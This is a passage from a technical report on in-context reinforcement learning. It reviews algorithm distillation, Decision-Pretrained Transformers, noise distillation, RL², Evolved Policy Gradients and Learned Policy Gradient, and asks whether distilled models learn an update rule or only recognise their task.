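This reasoning does not carry over to A3C with 100 actors. Laskin and colleagues saved each actor's history separately, but all the actors update the same weights. Each record therefore lacks about 99 per cent of the experience behind the teacher's updates, and the teacher's next action depends on events missing from the student's data. If the goal is in the top left corner, other actors have probably found it already, and the recorded actor will soon start moving that way for reasons its own history doesn't show. To predict that move, the student has to guess where the goal is. It can therefore lower its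 loss by inferring the task as well as by copying the update. The alignment researcher Sam Marks argued soon after the paper appeared that this kind of inference might be all the student does.

### Results in the dark rooms and Watermaze

The distilled student improved with frozen weights in all four environments. Laskin and colleagues averaged the results over five trained students, with 20 test runs each. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes in the dark rooms and 160 in Watermaze. They used RL², trained on a billion steps of its own interaction, as a rough upper limit. The student matched RL²'s final return in the dark rooms and came within 13 per cent of it in Watermaze, although it had learned only from recorded data.

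Laskin and colleagues changed the loss for the larger room, Dark Room (Hard), where most steps give no reward. They found that label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the teacher's action to the other actions, helped the student learn there. At their setting of 0.2, with five actions, the usual formula gives a target of 0.84 for the teacher's action and 0.04 for each of the others. A student trained this way acts more randomly than its teacher, which probably helps it find the goal.

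Expert distillation used the same network and the same multi-episode context as algorithm distillation, so the difference in results must come from the data. In Dark Room, Dark Room (Hard) and Watermaze, the return from expert distillation stayed flat or fell. The expert trajectories go straight to the goal, so they contain no examples of searching, which a student in an unfamiliar room has to do first. The student's context soon fills with behaviour unlike anything in its training data. In Key-to-Door, the return improved slightly because the random start sometimes put the agent next to the key.

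The comparison shows that expert data alone is not enough. But learning histories, unlike expert data, both contain exploration and show the agent gradually improving. A student might need examples of exploration without needing them in order of improvement.

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers evidence that in-context learning does not require ordered histories. It introduces the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns to predict the best action from a set of interactions with the same task. The interactions need not show any improvement, but training requires the best actions as targets. On 20 held-out goals in a 10 × 10 Dark Room, DPT was typically faster than an algorithm-distillation student at solving the task.

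The same experiments also support the idea that algorithm distillation copies gradual improvement. When the context came from random behaviour, the algorithm-distillation student did worse than DPT. The paper attributes this to algorithm distillation teaching a network to do better than the policy in its context, but not necessarily to find the best policy. A student that read the goal's location from its context and went there would not show this weakness.

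Laskin and colleagues had examined the same behaviour by filling the student's context with part of a teacher's history on a held-out Dark Room task, using excerpts that ranged from nearly random to nearly expert. The algorithm-distillation student improved on every excerpt until it was close to optimal, and it did so sooner with better excerpts. The expert-distillation student improved slightly and then stayed at about the level of the excerpt. The faster improvement with better excerpts is hard to interpret, because they also show the goal more often, which would help a student that only looks for the goal. The comparison with expert distillation is more informative, because both students received the same excerpts and only the algorithm-distillation student kept improving.

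### Learning faster than the teacher

The student learns faster than its teachers partly because the teachers used parallel actors. With 100 actors contributing to every A3C update, each actor's record shows rapid improvement, even though the algorithm may need a great deal of experience in total. A student that copies one of these records can improve just as rapidly with a single actor.

To check whether the gain depended on parallel actors, Laskin and colleagues trained A3C with one actor on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each. They kept every tenth episode, or 200 per task, and trained a student on the shortened histories. The student learned new tasks much faster than A3C did.

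Thinning also makes the improvement easier to detect. Four consecutive episodes cover 0.2 per cent of the original history but 2 per cent of the thinned one, so the policy changes much more within the student's context. But in-context learning becomes unstable if the histories are too sparse, according to *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025).

The speedup applies only to new tasks. Collecting the single-actor dataset alone took about 205 million environment steps, at 50 steps per episode, so the student reduces the total number of steps only if it later learns many new tasks.

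The student ended up performing only slightly worse than its teachers, but this may depend on how simple these tasks are. In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) trained students on histories from 10,000 simple but more varied grid-world tasks. On 1,024 unseen tasks, the students' average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes, whereas the teachers' histories ended at an average of 0.915.

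### How many training tasks the student needs

Laskin and colleagues varied the number of Key-to-Door training tasks and tested every student on the same set of tasks for 300 episodes.

| Training tasks | Improvement on the test tasks |
|---|---|
| 1, 9 or 18 | None |
| 37, 75 or 151 | Some, with poor overall performance |
| 1,212 or 2,424 | The best results |

A student with 18 training tasks can predict its teachers well by memorising 18 key-door pairs. Memorising gets harder as tasks are added, so a procedure that works for any pair becomes a better way to lower the loss. The Boolean network of Younger and colleagues relied on a similar shortcut.

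The best students still saw only 18 or 37 per cent of the possible tasks, so they cannot have relied only on a memorised list of key and door pairs. However, across 1,212 tasks, each of the 81 squares held the key about 15 times on average, and the door equally often. A new task was therefore mostly a new combination of familiar locations.

Dark Room allows even less novelty. With 2,000 histories and at most 81 goals, the student trained on about 25 or more histories per training goal, and any goal held out for testing would have been next to goals used in training.

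Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) found the method hard to train when they repeated it in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* with a Q-learning teacher and randomly chosen training settings. With 60 Dark Room goals and 1,000 histories, they had to try more than 400 settings to find the best standard student, but just over 20 for a student with an added layer that detects repeated sequences. With 100 Key-to-Door goals, the standard student did not converge within their limit of 10,000 training steps. The 2022 results therefore depend on careful tuning as well as on many tasks.

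### An LSTM that copies A3C

In an appendix, Laskin and colleagues replaced the transformer with an LSTM and trained it on the A3C histories from Key-to-Door. This makes the student a recurrent network and the teacher a policy-gradient learner, the combination this report examines.

At each step the LSTM received the previous observation, action and reward, each converted to a vector, and updated its 512-unit hidden state. A separate two-layer network, 256 units wide, combined the LSTM's output with the current observation and produced the action probabilities. The policy therefore received the current observation directly, and the LSTM summarised the past. The team chose the three sizes by grid search, using the reward the student earned on the task.

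The LSTM learned in context: its return rose over 300 episodes (15,000 steps) while its weights were frozen. A recurrent network can therefore acquire a learning procedure that works from a policy-gradient teacher's recorded actions, without access to the teacher's weights or action probabilities.

The appendix gives only learning curves, so it does not show what the hidden state contained. To do well in Key-to-Door, the student needs the coordinates of the key and the door, whether it already has the key, and some measure of how reliably it should go straight to them. The LSTM could have learned to store this information and move more and more directly towards the door, without computing anything like a policy-gradient step. Miller and colleagues could rule out such alternatives for their bandit student because they examined its state variables.

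The transformer consistently did better than the LSTM, so Laskin and colleagues used it for everything else. They saw this as part of a wider pattern of transformers outperforming recurrent networks at predicting sequences. The transformer may also have an advantage in this task because it can look up the step at which a reward arrived, whereas the LSTM needs to have stored the location at that step.

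The ranking differed for RL². In Dark Room, its LSTM and transformer versions reached similar final returns, but the transformer was less stable, so the team used the LSTM for RL² elsewhere. The transformer's advantage may therefore depend on the training method.

### The four tests

The experiments don't show whether the student can improve past the training horizon (test 1), because the teachers trained until they converged, which left little room for further progress. Although the student ran for 1,000 episodes and saw only a few in any one training sequence, the sequences together covered every stage of learning, so it never had to go beyond the stages in its data.

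In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) tested longer runs directly. Their transformers closely matched the actions and updates of UCB and Q-learning teachers. On longer runs, the UCB student lost less accuracy than the Q-learning student. UCB only adds to its counts and totals, while each Q-learning update builds on earlier estimates, so errors can feed into later updates. The size of a policy-gradient step also depends on the current policy, so A3C is probably more like Q-learning in this respect.

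The student passes test 2 because it learns a new task from the same family. The clearest evidence comes from the bandit when the teacher is UCB, and from Key-to-Door when the teacher is a policy-gradient algorithm. One limitation is that the goal never moved during a run. According to the survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), histories from unchanging tasks may not teach a student to detect change. A student that has settled on one square has no example of a teacher abandoning a goal that no longer gives a reward.

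The experiments did not include Test 3, on another family of tasks, because Laskin and colleagues trained a separate student for each environment. The test would also have been difficult because the final layer has one output for each action seen in training, so the student cannot use a new set of actions. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (2023) describes a version without that layer. This version must infer what each action does from the context.

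The student does not pass test 4, which requires a higher return than any in its training histories. The teachers finished slightly ahead, but they were so close to the optimum that the student had little room to beat them. Ma and colleagues repeated Key-to-Door with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Their teacher ended well short of the optimum, which left more room for improvement, but the distilled students were still limited by its performance. DPT, which learned from optimal actions, earned a higher return on the same task.

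## Whether the distilled model learns or only recognises its task

A student can pass test 2, improving at an unfamiliar task of a familiar kind, without having acquired the teacher's learning rule. Sam Marks raised this objection to the DeepMind results in 2022. In Dark Room, the agent observes its own position and the goal never moves, so one reward is enough to locate the goal. The student therefore needs only a simple heuristic: wander until the context contains a reward, then return to the square where the reward arrived. Marks suspected that the students had learned roughly this, along with a tendency to act about as clumsily as the agent in their context.

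Marks also thought that 81 goal squares in one room hardly count as 81 different tasks. The evidence would be stronger if a student trained on Dark Room then learned a very different task in context, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. That would be test 3, which Laskin and colleagues did not run.

The failure of expert distillation also fits Marks's explanation. Every expert episode reaches the goal, so the training data contains no failed searches and the student can't learn to respond to a missing reward. Marks expected the student to pick some goal and keep walking there whether or not a reward followed.

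### Replies and evidence

One commenter accepted that the heuristic might explain the results but thought the student could also be copying some of the algorithm. Another pointed to Watermaze, where the student works from camera images and has to find a platform in a continuous space. Images make the heuristic harder to follow, but a student that remembers what the walls looked like at the platform could still follow it.

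The commenter who raised Watermaze also asked why the student is so bad at "pretending to be bad". If it copies whole learning histories, it should perform poorly for as long as the agents in those histories did. The commenter suggested that repeating a successful episode may be such an easy pattern that it dominates the student's predictions. Laskin and colleagues instead attribute the student's faster improvement to the parallel actors.

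The published learning curves cannot show whether the student learns its task or only recognises it, because each curve is an average over 100 runs. Even if the return in every run jumped as soon as the student found the goal, the average would rise smoothly because the jumps would come at different times.

Marks's heuristic does worse on the bandit if the arms pay at random, as they do in the RL² bandits that Laskin and colleagues based theirs on. Suppose arm 1 pays 90 per cent of the time and arm 2 pays 60 per cent. An agent that stays after a reward and switches after a failure will pick arm 1 on about 80 per cent of pulls, however long it plays, while a rule that keeps count of each arm's results approaches 100 per cent. The distilled student performed nearly as well as UCB with ten arms, even after the swap between odd and even arms, so it was probably accumulating evidence. But its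 teacher was UCB, so the result does not show what a student of A3C learns.

In Key-to-Door, the students succeed on new key-door pairs, so they are not recalling tasks from a memorised list. They could still be reading the goal from their rewards, as Marks's heuristic does. Extended to two rewards (go to the square of the first, then to the square of the second), that heuristic works for any pair, including pairs that never occurred in training.

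### What the log loss teaches

The training loss gives a more general answer. Let x be the student's input, and let P(a | x) be the frequency with which the teacher takes action a when the record looks like x. The expected loss at x is

−Σ_a P(a | x) log π(a | x) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ π).

The first term is the entropy of the teacher's choices, which the student cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only if π equals P. The ideal student therefore reproduces the teacher's average behaviour given x. Ma and colleagues write this as an average over possible tasks, in which Bayes' rule gives the weight of each task M:

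P(M | x) = ρ(M)P(x | M) / Σ_M′ ρ(M′)P(x | M′).

Here ρ(M) is the share of training histories from task M. Ma and colleagues interpret the result as inferring the task from the history, then acting as the teacher would on that task. How much the inference matters depends on what x leaves out.

If the student sees the complete history and a teacher such as UCB uses only that history, then the teacher's choice for a given history is the same in every task. Averaging over tasks doesn't change that choice, so the ideal student follows the teacher's rule.

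A3C with a single actor is almost as simple. Its actions also depend on its random initial weights, which are not in the record. But the task affects only the observations and rewards, which are all in the record, so also knowing the task would reveal nothing more about those weights. The ideal student averages A3C's behaviour over the possible initial weights, which still gives a learning rule that treats all goals alike.

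*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* calls data compliant if the next action, given the record so far, does not depend on the task. A context window of a few episodes makes the data non-compliant because the teacher's weights still reflect rewards that have dropped out of the window. The teacher's movements therefore contain information about the goal even when the window contains no rewards.

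Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a half-trained teacher moves towards it with probability 0.8. If the window contains a single unrewarded step to the left, the ideal student assigns probability 0.8 to a goal on the left. Its next step is to the left with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which correctly predicts what a teacher would do. When the student is used on its own, however, the step in the window was its own and may have been random, in which case the correct probability of a goal on the left is still 0.5. The student still treats the step as evidence of where the goal is, and tends to continue in that direction until rewards, or their absence, correct it.

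Thinning has a similar effect, because the student has to predict the result of updates that the teacher made during the missing episodes.

The parallel actors create the largest gap between what the student sees and what drives the teacher's updates. If a wandering actor has a 5 per cent chance of finding the goal in its first episode, the chance that at least one of 100 actors finds it is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent. Updates to the shared weights will therefore almost certainly start moving the actors towards the goal after the first round of episodes, even though about 95 per cent of the individual records contain no reward. For those records, the student can predict the updates only from regularities in the task family: there is one goal, it stays in place, and teachers gradually move towards it.

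Even a model that imitated the A3C data perfectly would therefore rely partly on recognising its task. This part of its skill should fail in a family of tasks where the same knowledge is false.

There is also evidence that students copy more than the goal. According to *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025), earlier in-context methods tend to reproduce the teacher's suboptimal behaviour. A student that only went to the last rewarded square would reproduce less of this inefficiency. To address the problem, the paper has the student also learn, in context, to predict how the environment responds to actions, and then plan with those predictions. The predictions can be accurate even if the teacher acted poorly.

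### How much of the teacher fits in the student

The LSTM student was too small to track the A3C teacher's weights one by one. The two weight matrices between the teacher's three hidden layers contain 32,768 weights, and the optimiser's running averages bring the total to about 98,000 numbers. The student carried 1,024 numbers from step to step, an output and a memory cell for each of its 512 units.

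The transformer student is limited in another way, because it computes everything from the steps in its window. Each step consists of one of 81 positions, one of five actions, and a reward of 0 or 1, which is less than 10 bits. Four Key-to-Door episodes of 50 steps therefore contain less than 2,000 bits, or about a sixteenth of a bit for each of the teacher's hidden weights.

These figures are estimates, and they do not rule out every form of policy-gradient learning. A network's weights are highly redundant, and the policy they produce in a 9 × 9 room can be described with far fewer numbers. Each square has five action probabilities, four of them free because the five sum to one, so 81 squares need 324 numbers, or 648 if the policy also depends on whether the agent has the key. A critic adds 81 or 162 values. An LSTM state of 1,024 numbers has room for such a table, and the network could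 in principle apply actor-critic updates to it. But the coordinates of the key and the door take only four numbers, and storing the table instead gives a lower log loss only if it predicts the teacher's actions better.

### Histories in which nobody learns

If a model can improve in context only by copying a learning rule, it should not improve when its training histories contain no learning. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*. They started with a demonstrator that could already do the task. In the grid worlds this was a program given the goal's location, and in Watermaze it was an agent trained with PPO.

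To fake a learning history, they swapped the demonstrator's action for a random one with probability ε. They started at ε = 1, so the first episodes were entirely random, and reduced ε slightly after every action until it reached 0. The last 10 per cent of the data came from the demonstrator without noise. They then trained a transformer on these histories, as in algorithm distillation.

The demonstrator heads for the goal from the start, and only the noise changes, on a fixed schedule. The histories therefore look like progress, although the rewards in them have no effect on later behaviour. Averaged over tasks, the student can improve only by inferring from its context where the goal is and how much noise to expect.

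The students still improved with frozen weights. In Dark Room they trained on 65 goals and learned to reach the other 16, and they also learned unseen tasks in Key-to-Door and Watermaze. Return on new goals can therefore rise even when the data contain no learning rule, and such a rise was the main evidence in the 2022 experiments. The A3C students may still have learned a rule, but their improvement alone does not show that they did.

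In a second set of experiments, Zisman and colleagues stopped reducing ε before it reached 0, so even the best policy in the data earned only 40 per cent of the optimal return in Dark Room and 50 per cent in the other two environments.

| Environment | Unseen tasks | Best policy in the data | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 16 | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door | 200 | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 200 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

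These students pass test 4 if the standard is the average return of the best policy in the data, though single noisy episodes may have had higher returns by luck. The result is surprising because a perfect predictor that sampled from its own output would repeat the remaining noise and get only about the same return as the demonstrator. The students probably do better by acting less randomly than the demonstrator, for instance by choosing the most likely action each time. Random errors are spread over all the actions, so the most likely action is usually the one the demonstrator would have taken without noise. This would not correct a systematic fault in a policy-gradient teacher, such as always stopping at the key.

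The method stops working when the demonstrator is too weak. In Key-to-Door, the student beat a demonstrator that earned 30 per cent of the optimal return, though it had trouble learning to find the door. With a demonstrator that earned 15 per cent, it learned to find the key but not the door. Zisman and colleagues suggest that the data contained too few examples of the agent reaching the door.

The speed of the apparent learning also mattered. With the total amount of data fixed, Key-to-Door students did best when the noise faded over about 2,000 episodes per task, and worse at 200, 4,000 and 10,000. Zisman and colleagues think that fast schedules show too little exploration and that slow ones make the improvement too hard to see. In a slow schedule the noise barely changes within one context window, so the best prediction is more behaviour of the same quality. A student that starts out acting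 randomly then tends to keep doing so. This looks like the second part of Marks's explanation, the tendency to match the competence of the agent in the context.

### Optimal actions as targets

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) does not need training data that shows any improvement. Each training example consists of a set of interactions, possibly random, with one task, a query state, and the best action in that state.

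On the 20 held-out Dark Room goals, DPT earned a return of 61.5 when its context held random episodes with an average return of 1.1. When the context contained a step onto the goal, DPT went straight to the goal, as Marks's heuristic would.

The network also handled uncertain rewards, matching UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard exploration methods, on five-armed bandits with noisy payouts. Its training never required it to explore, but it does so because it samples its actions from its prediction. When several arms could still be the best, the prediction is spread across them and the network tries them all. The prediction narrows as evidence accumulates.

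*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* proves that an ideal DPT carries out posterior sampling. This method draws one possible task according to its probability given the data, acts optimally for that task, adds the results to the data and repeats. For bandits the policy is

π(a | D) = Σ_M P(M | D) · π*_M(a),

where D is the data and π*_M the best policy for task M. It is the distillation formula with the best policy in place of the teacher. For tasks with several steps, the theorem requires the network to condition on its earlier choices in the episode as well, so that it acts on one consistent guess about the task. The experiments used the simpler version without this.

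Posterior sampling is a legitimate learning algorithm. For small tasks with finitely many states, the paper proves that DPT's total shortfall from the optimum over K episodes grows no faster than √K, up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. An agent that gathers evidence to narrow down a large set of possible tasks is both recognising its task and learning it.

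The bound contains a factor C, however, which limits how much more common any task can be in testing than in training. If a test task had zero probability in training, C is infinite and the guarantee disappears. Williams's result for REINFORCE, that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward, does not depend on any earlier set of tasks. A student that only recognises its task can therefore be very fast within the family it was trained on, but it has no guarantee outside that family. A student that had copied the policy-gradient rule would be slower but should keep working there.

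The same paper also shows that the choice of data-collecting algorithm matters little to DPT. Any two compliant sources that cover the same situations produce the same ideal network, whether Thompson sampling or PPO collected the data. In the experiment, PPO trained on 80 Dark Room goals for 1,000 episodes each. Its records served as context, and the policies it learned supplied the target actions. This version of DPT performed about as well as the one with optimal targets, and better than an algorithm-distillation student trained on the same data.

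DPT can also use regularities that the data-collecting algorithm ignored. In one bandit experiment, the payouts were linear functions of hidden features of the arms. Thompson sampling collected the training data, treating the arms as unrelated. DPT learned new bandits much faster than this algorithm and nearly matched LinUCB, a specialised method that receives the features as input. So within the family of tasks it was trained on, a model that recognises its task can outperform the learning rule that produced its data.

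### Inside the trained networks

Performance curves alone can't show which computation a student uses, and some recent work looks at the computations directly. Most of the theory concerns the critic's side of actor-critic learning. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* describes a proof by Wang and colleagues that a transformer with suitable weights can estimate state values by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next state. Each layer performs one update,

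w_{l+1} = w_l + Σ_i (R_{i+1} + γw_l·φ_{i+1} − w_l·φ_i)φ_i,

where φ_i is a vector describing state i and w·φ the estimated value. In this construction, a network with four layers can make four updates before it produces an output.

That proof uses linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) extends the analysis to standard attention. It also reports that one fixed set of weights estimated values for many tasks and policies whose true values differed widely, so the network is unlikely to have memorised those values. But the teacher is a policy-gradient learner, so it has to change the policy as well as estimate values for it.

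Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, include this second part. They trained a single block of linear attention to reproduce an actor-critic teacher's updates. Its input contained 20 steps of experience, the current critic weights w and the current policy parameters λ, and its target was the teacher's new w and λ. The policy update is

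λ ← λ + (α/n) Σ_i γ^i δ_i g_i,

where n is the number of steps, δ_i is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one, and g_i is the gradient of log π. In the bandit example, g was e_a − π.

After training on 5,000 randomly generated tasks with nine states and four actions, the block's weights had the structure that Liang and Lai had derived by hand, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. On 100 unseen tasks, repeated updates by the frozen block produced almost the same returns as the teacher's updates, in both short and long runs. A second block, trained on SARSA, a method that learns action values, also matched its teacher on a cliff-walking task unlike its random training tasks.

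This is the clearest case here of a network that computes a policy-gradient update, but its training task was much easier than in algorithm distillation. The network received the teacher's parameters and was trained to output their next values, whereas a distilled student receives only actions and rewards. Ordinary program code stored the parameters between updates and chose the actions. The input also included a precomputed g. When Liang and Lai replaced it with the raw features of the chosen actions, the block no longer recovered the exact policy update, probably because g depends on the policy's probabilities, which require exponentials and a division, while linear attention can only multiply and add.

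The proof that training finds the right weights is also limited, because it requires training to start near the solution. In the experiments, training reached the solution when the weights that matter started at small random values and the rest started at zero.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined what a network learned when it was given no update to copy. They used the DPT method to train a three-layer transformer on 5 × 5 grids and branching mazes. Every task had a new reward location and new random vectors as observations, so the network had to work out from its context how the places were connected. On the grids, it performed almost perfectly after finding the reward once, and it took shortcuts through squares it had never visited.

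Fang and Rajan tested for value estimates by training linear decoders on the network's internal activity. On the grids, they could decode something like a value for each square, but it matched the straight-line distance to the goal better than the number of moves needed to reach it. In the branching mazes, the decoded values were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too short a range to guide the agent. They also tested for planning by blocking the network's access to memories of places between the agent and the goal. The network still chose correctly, which counts against step-by-step planning.

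On the grids, the network seems to have built a map, calculated the direction from its current square to the goal and moved that way. In the branching mazes, it marked the remembered steps that lay on the path between the entrance and the reward. If it was on that path, it used the marked steps to choose a branch. Otherwise, it went back towards the entrance. This default works well because only six of the 127 places in the test maze require a choice between left and right.

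The grid strategy is close to Marks's heuristic, but the network also builds a map for each new task. It shows that a network can learn quickly from rewards in an unfamiliar place without anything resembling a policy-gradient step. But Fang and Rajan trained their network on optimal actions, so it had no gradual improvement to reproduce, and a student of A3C might work differently. The same methods could test such a student. If its actions stayed the same when researchers blocked its access to all but the current position and the last rewarded step, it would be following Marks's heuristic. A student that had copied A3C should also respond to how often each action had led to reward and how likely its policy already was to choose it.

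## Learning rules found by maximising reward instead of by imitation

Distillation trains a student to match its teacher's actions, whatever reward those actions earn. Researchers can also drop the teacher and use the outer loop to train the learning rule directly, maximising the reward an agent earns while it learns. The resulting rule need not resemble policy gradient or any other known algorithm.

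A learning rule found by maximising reward can update a network's hidden state or another network's weights. In RL², which Laskin and colleagues used as a reference for their students, the rule updates a recurrent network's hidden state, as it does in a distilled student. In Learned Policy Gradient and its successor DiscoRL, one network computes changes to the weights of another.

### RL²: reward over a whole trial

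Duan and colleagues draw a task at random and let a recurrent network play it for n episodes, a series they call a trial. At each step the network receives the observation, its previous action, the reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its hidden state resets only when a new trial brings a new task. The outer loop changes the weights φ to maximise

J(φ) = E_M[Σ_t γ^t r_t],

where M is the task and the sum runs over every step of all n episodes. A poor first episode therefore costs little if it shows the network where the reward is. With a separate sum for each episode, the network would have no reason to explore for the sake of the next one.

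The outer loop was TRPO, a policy-gradient method and the predecessor of PPO. The network was a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with 256 units. On bandits whose payout probabilities were drawn evenly between 0 and 1, it earned these average totals over 1,000 new problems:

| Setting | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
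| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² can slightly outperform the standard algorithms in short runs because it is trained for exactly that number of pulls, while they are mostly designed for good long-run performance. In the hardest setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, it falls well behind. Duan and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture to imitate the Gittins index, and it did not fall behind, so the architecture could represent a better rule than the one found with TRPO.

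The pattern was similar on small random worlds with ten states, five actions and episodes of ten steps. RL² earned more than the best hand-designed method over 10 episodes (156.2 against 150.2) but less over 100 (1,913.7 against 1,973.9). Ten episodes allow only about two visits to each state-action pair, too few for reliable estimates, and Duan and colleagues think RL² did better there because it settled on a good option sooner.

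In the third experiment, the network had to find a target in a maze using camera images. It trained on 1,000 layouts of 5 × 5 cells, with two episodes per layout, and then played 1,000 new ones. In the best training run, it took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. When Duan and colleagues let it continue, it took 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 steps in the next three episodes, losing about a third of the gain. The network sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

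The test least like the training tasks used mazes of 9 × 9 cells. The network reached the target in about 97 per cent of them, and its average path fell from 180.1 steps in the first episode to 151.8 in the second. But the images, actions and goal were the same as in training, so this was only a harder version of test 2 (a new task from the same family).

### What the recurrent learners learn

In the same year, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained LSTMs in much the same way in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, with an actor-critic method as the outer loop. One of their bandit tasks shows how much the inner rule can differ from the policy gradient that produced it. The agent has five pulls and eleven arms to choose from. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount identifies the arm that gives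 5.

A guess among the first ten arms earns 1.4 on average, and the eleventh arm only 0.55. The trained network pulls the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times, for an expected total of 20.55. A REINFORCE learner with an ordinary baseline would become less likely to pull the eleventh arm after its low payout. It cannot use the payout to identify the best arm, whereas the LSTM's frozen weights encode which arm each payout indicates.

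The network also adjusted how fast it learned. Wang and colleagues tested it on bandits whose payouts changed during a run and fitted a simple learning model to its choices. The fitted learning rate was higher in runs where the payouts changed quickly. The REINFORCE bandit learner could not make this adjustment because its α is constant.

These abilities depend on what the training tasks have in common. Networks trained on pairs of arms whose payout probabilities always added up to 1 performed about as well as the Gittins index on such pairs. In these pairs, a failure on one arm is evidence that the other pays out more often. That inference is invalid when the arms are independent, and there the same networks did worse than networks trained on independent arms. Networks transferred better when only the difficulty changed. Those trained on arms that paid out 25 and 75 per cent of the time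 also did well at 40 and 60 per cent.

In the task with the most varied observations, the agent sees two photographs and has to find out which one earns a reward. Wang and colleagues tested the network on photographs it had never seen, and from the second trial onwards it always chose the rewarded one. However, the task was the same as in training, and only 43 per cent of the training runs with the better architecture reached this level.

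This simple design is hard to beat within a task family. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (Beck, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that recurrent networks combined with a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another, outperformed every specialised method evaluated.

The hidden state may explain why improvement stops. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent agents as in RL² on mazes and on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. Once an agent had adapted to a new task, its hidden state traced the same closed loop in every episode, although nothing reset it between episodes. After a small disturbance, the hidden state soon returned to the loop.

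Because the agent's state always returns to the same loop, its memory of the solution is robust. But unlike the bandit learner's preference difference d, such a state cannot accumulate many small improvements. Li and colleagues studied agents that had already solved their tasks, so it is unclear whether the loop also forms while there is still much to learn.

### Evolved Policy Gradients: learning the loss

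Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, in *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018), separated the rule from the agent. The agent is an ordinary policy network that learns by gradient descent, but a second network computes the loss from the agent's recent history. The outer loop improves this loss network by trial and error:

1. Make several variants of its parameters φ by adding random noise ε_v to each.
2. Train new agents from scratch with each variant, on randomly drawn tasks.
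3. Measure the average return F of the finished agents.
4. Move φ towards the variants whose agents did best.

The last step is

φ ← φ + (δ/Vσ) Σ_v F(φ + σε_v)ε_v,

where V is the number of variants, σ the size of the noise and δ the step size. No gradient has to pass through the agent's learning, but every measurement of F requires complete training runs. To get started, Houthooft and colleagues mixed in PPO's loss and gradually reduced its share to zero.

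On simulated robots with randomised bodies, the learned loss trained agents faster than PPO did. In most of these tests, the loss took the agent's observations, actions and action probabilities as input, but not its rewards. Those inputs are enough to work out what kind of body the robot has, and the goal of hopping forwards was already built into the loss. When the task could reward either direction, the loss network also needed the reward as an input.

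RL² solved one such two-way task almost at once, while agents trained with the evolved loss took thousands of steps to reach a similar level. Houthooft and colleagues argue that RL² gains this speed by being less general. They tested this with a four-legged robot that was trained with goals to its right and then had to walk to goals on its left. They report that the evolved loss could train agents outside its training range. The body, observations and actions remained the same, so this too belongs under test 2.

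### Learned Policy Gradient, step by step

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) introduces Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), a rule intended to work in entirely different environments. LPG is an LSTM with parameters η that specifies how to update an agent's weights θ.

1. The agent produces two outputs for each state s: its policy π and a prediction vector y(s). The vector consists of 30 numbers that add up to 1, and nobody specifies what they should predict.
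2. The agent acts for 20 steps. For each step, LPG receives the reward, a flag for the end of an episode, the discount factor γ, the probability π(a | s) of the action taken, and the predictions y for the current and next states.
3. The LSTM reads these 20 steps from last to first. At each one it outputs a number π̂, which sets how strongly to reinforce the action, and a vector ŷ, which is the new target for the prediction.
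4. The agent moves its weights in the direction

Δθ ∝ E[π̂ ∇log π(a | s) − α_y ∇KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ)].

The first term is the REINFORCE update with π̂ in place of (R − b), so the basic form of the policy gradient is built in and LPG has to learn the multiplier π̂. The second term moves the agent's prediction towards its target, weighted by α_y.

Returns are easy to compute backwards, because R_t = r_t + γR_{t+1}. With rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a backward pass gives returns of 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and has to store only one number. A network reading forwards would have to evaluate the first action before receiving the reward.

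The predictions matter because an episode can last up to 2,000 steps, and rewards beyond the current 20 steps can influence π̂ only if y already carries information about them. A3C uses the value estimate V(s_{t+k}) for this. LPG starts without such an estimate and has to learn both what y should represent and how to use it.

The outer loop finds η by differentiating through the agent's updates. For an agent with one weight and a single update, let g = ∇log π and let J be the return of the updated agent. Leaving out the prediction term, the new weight is θ′ = θ + αgπ̂, and the chain rule gives

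dJ/dη = (dJ/dθ′) · αg · (dπ̂/dη).

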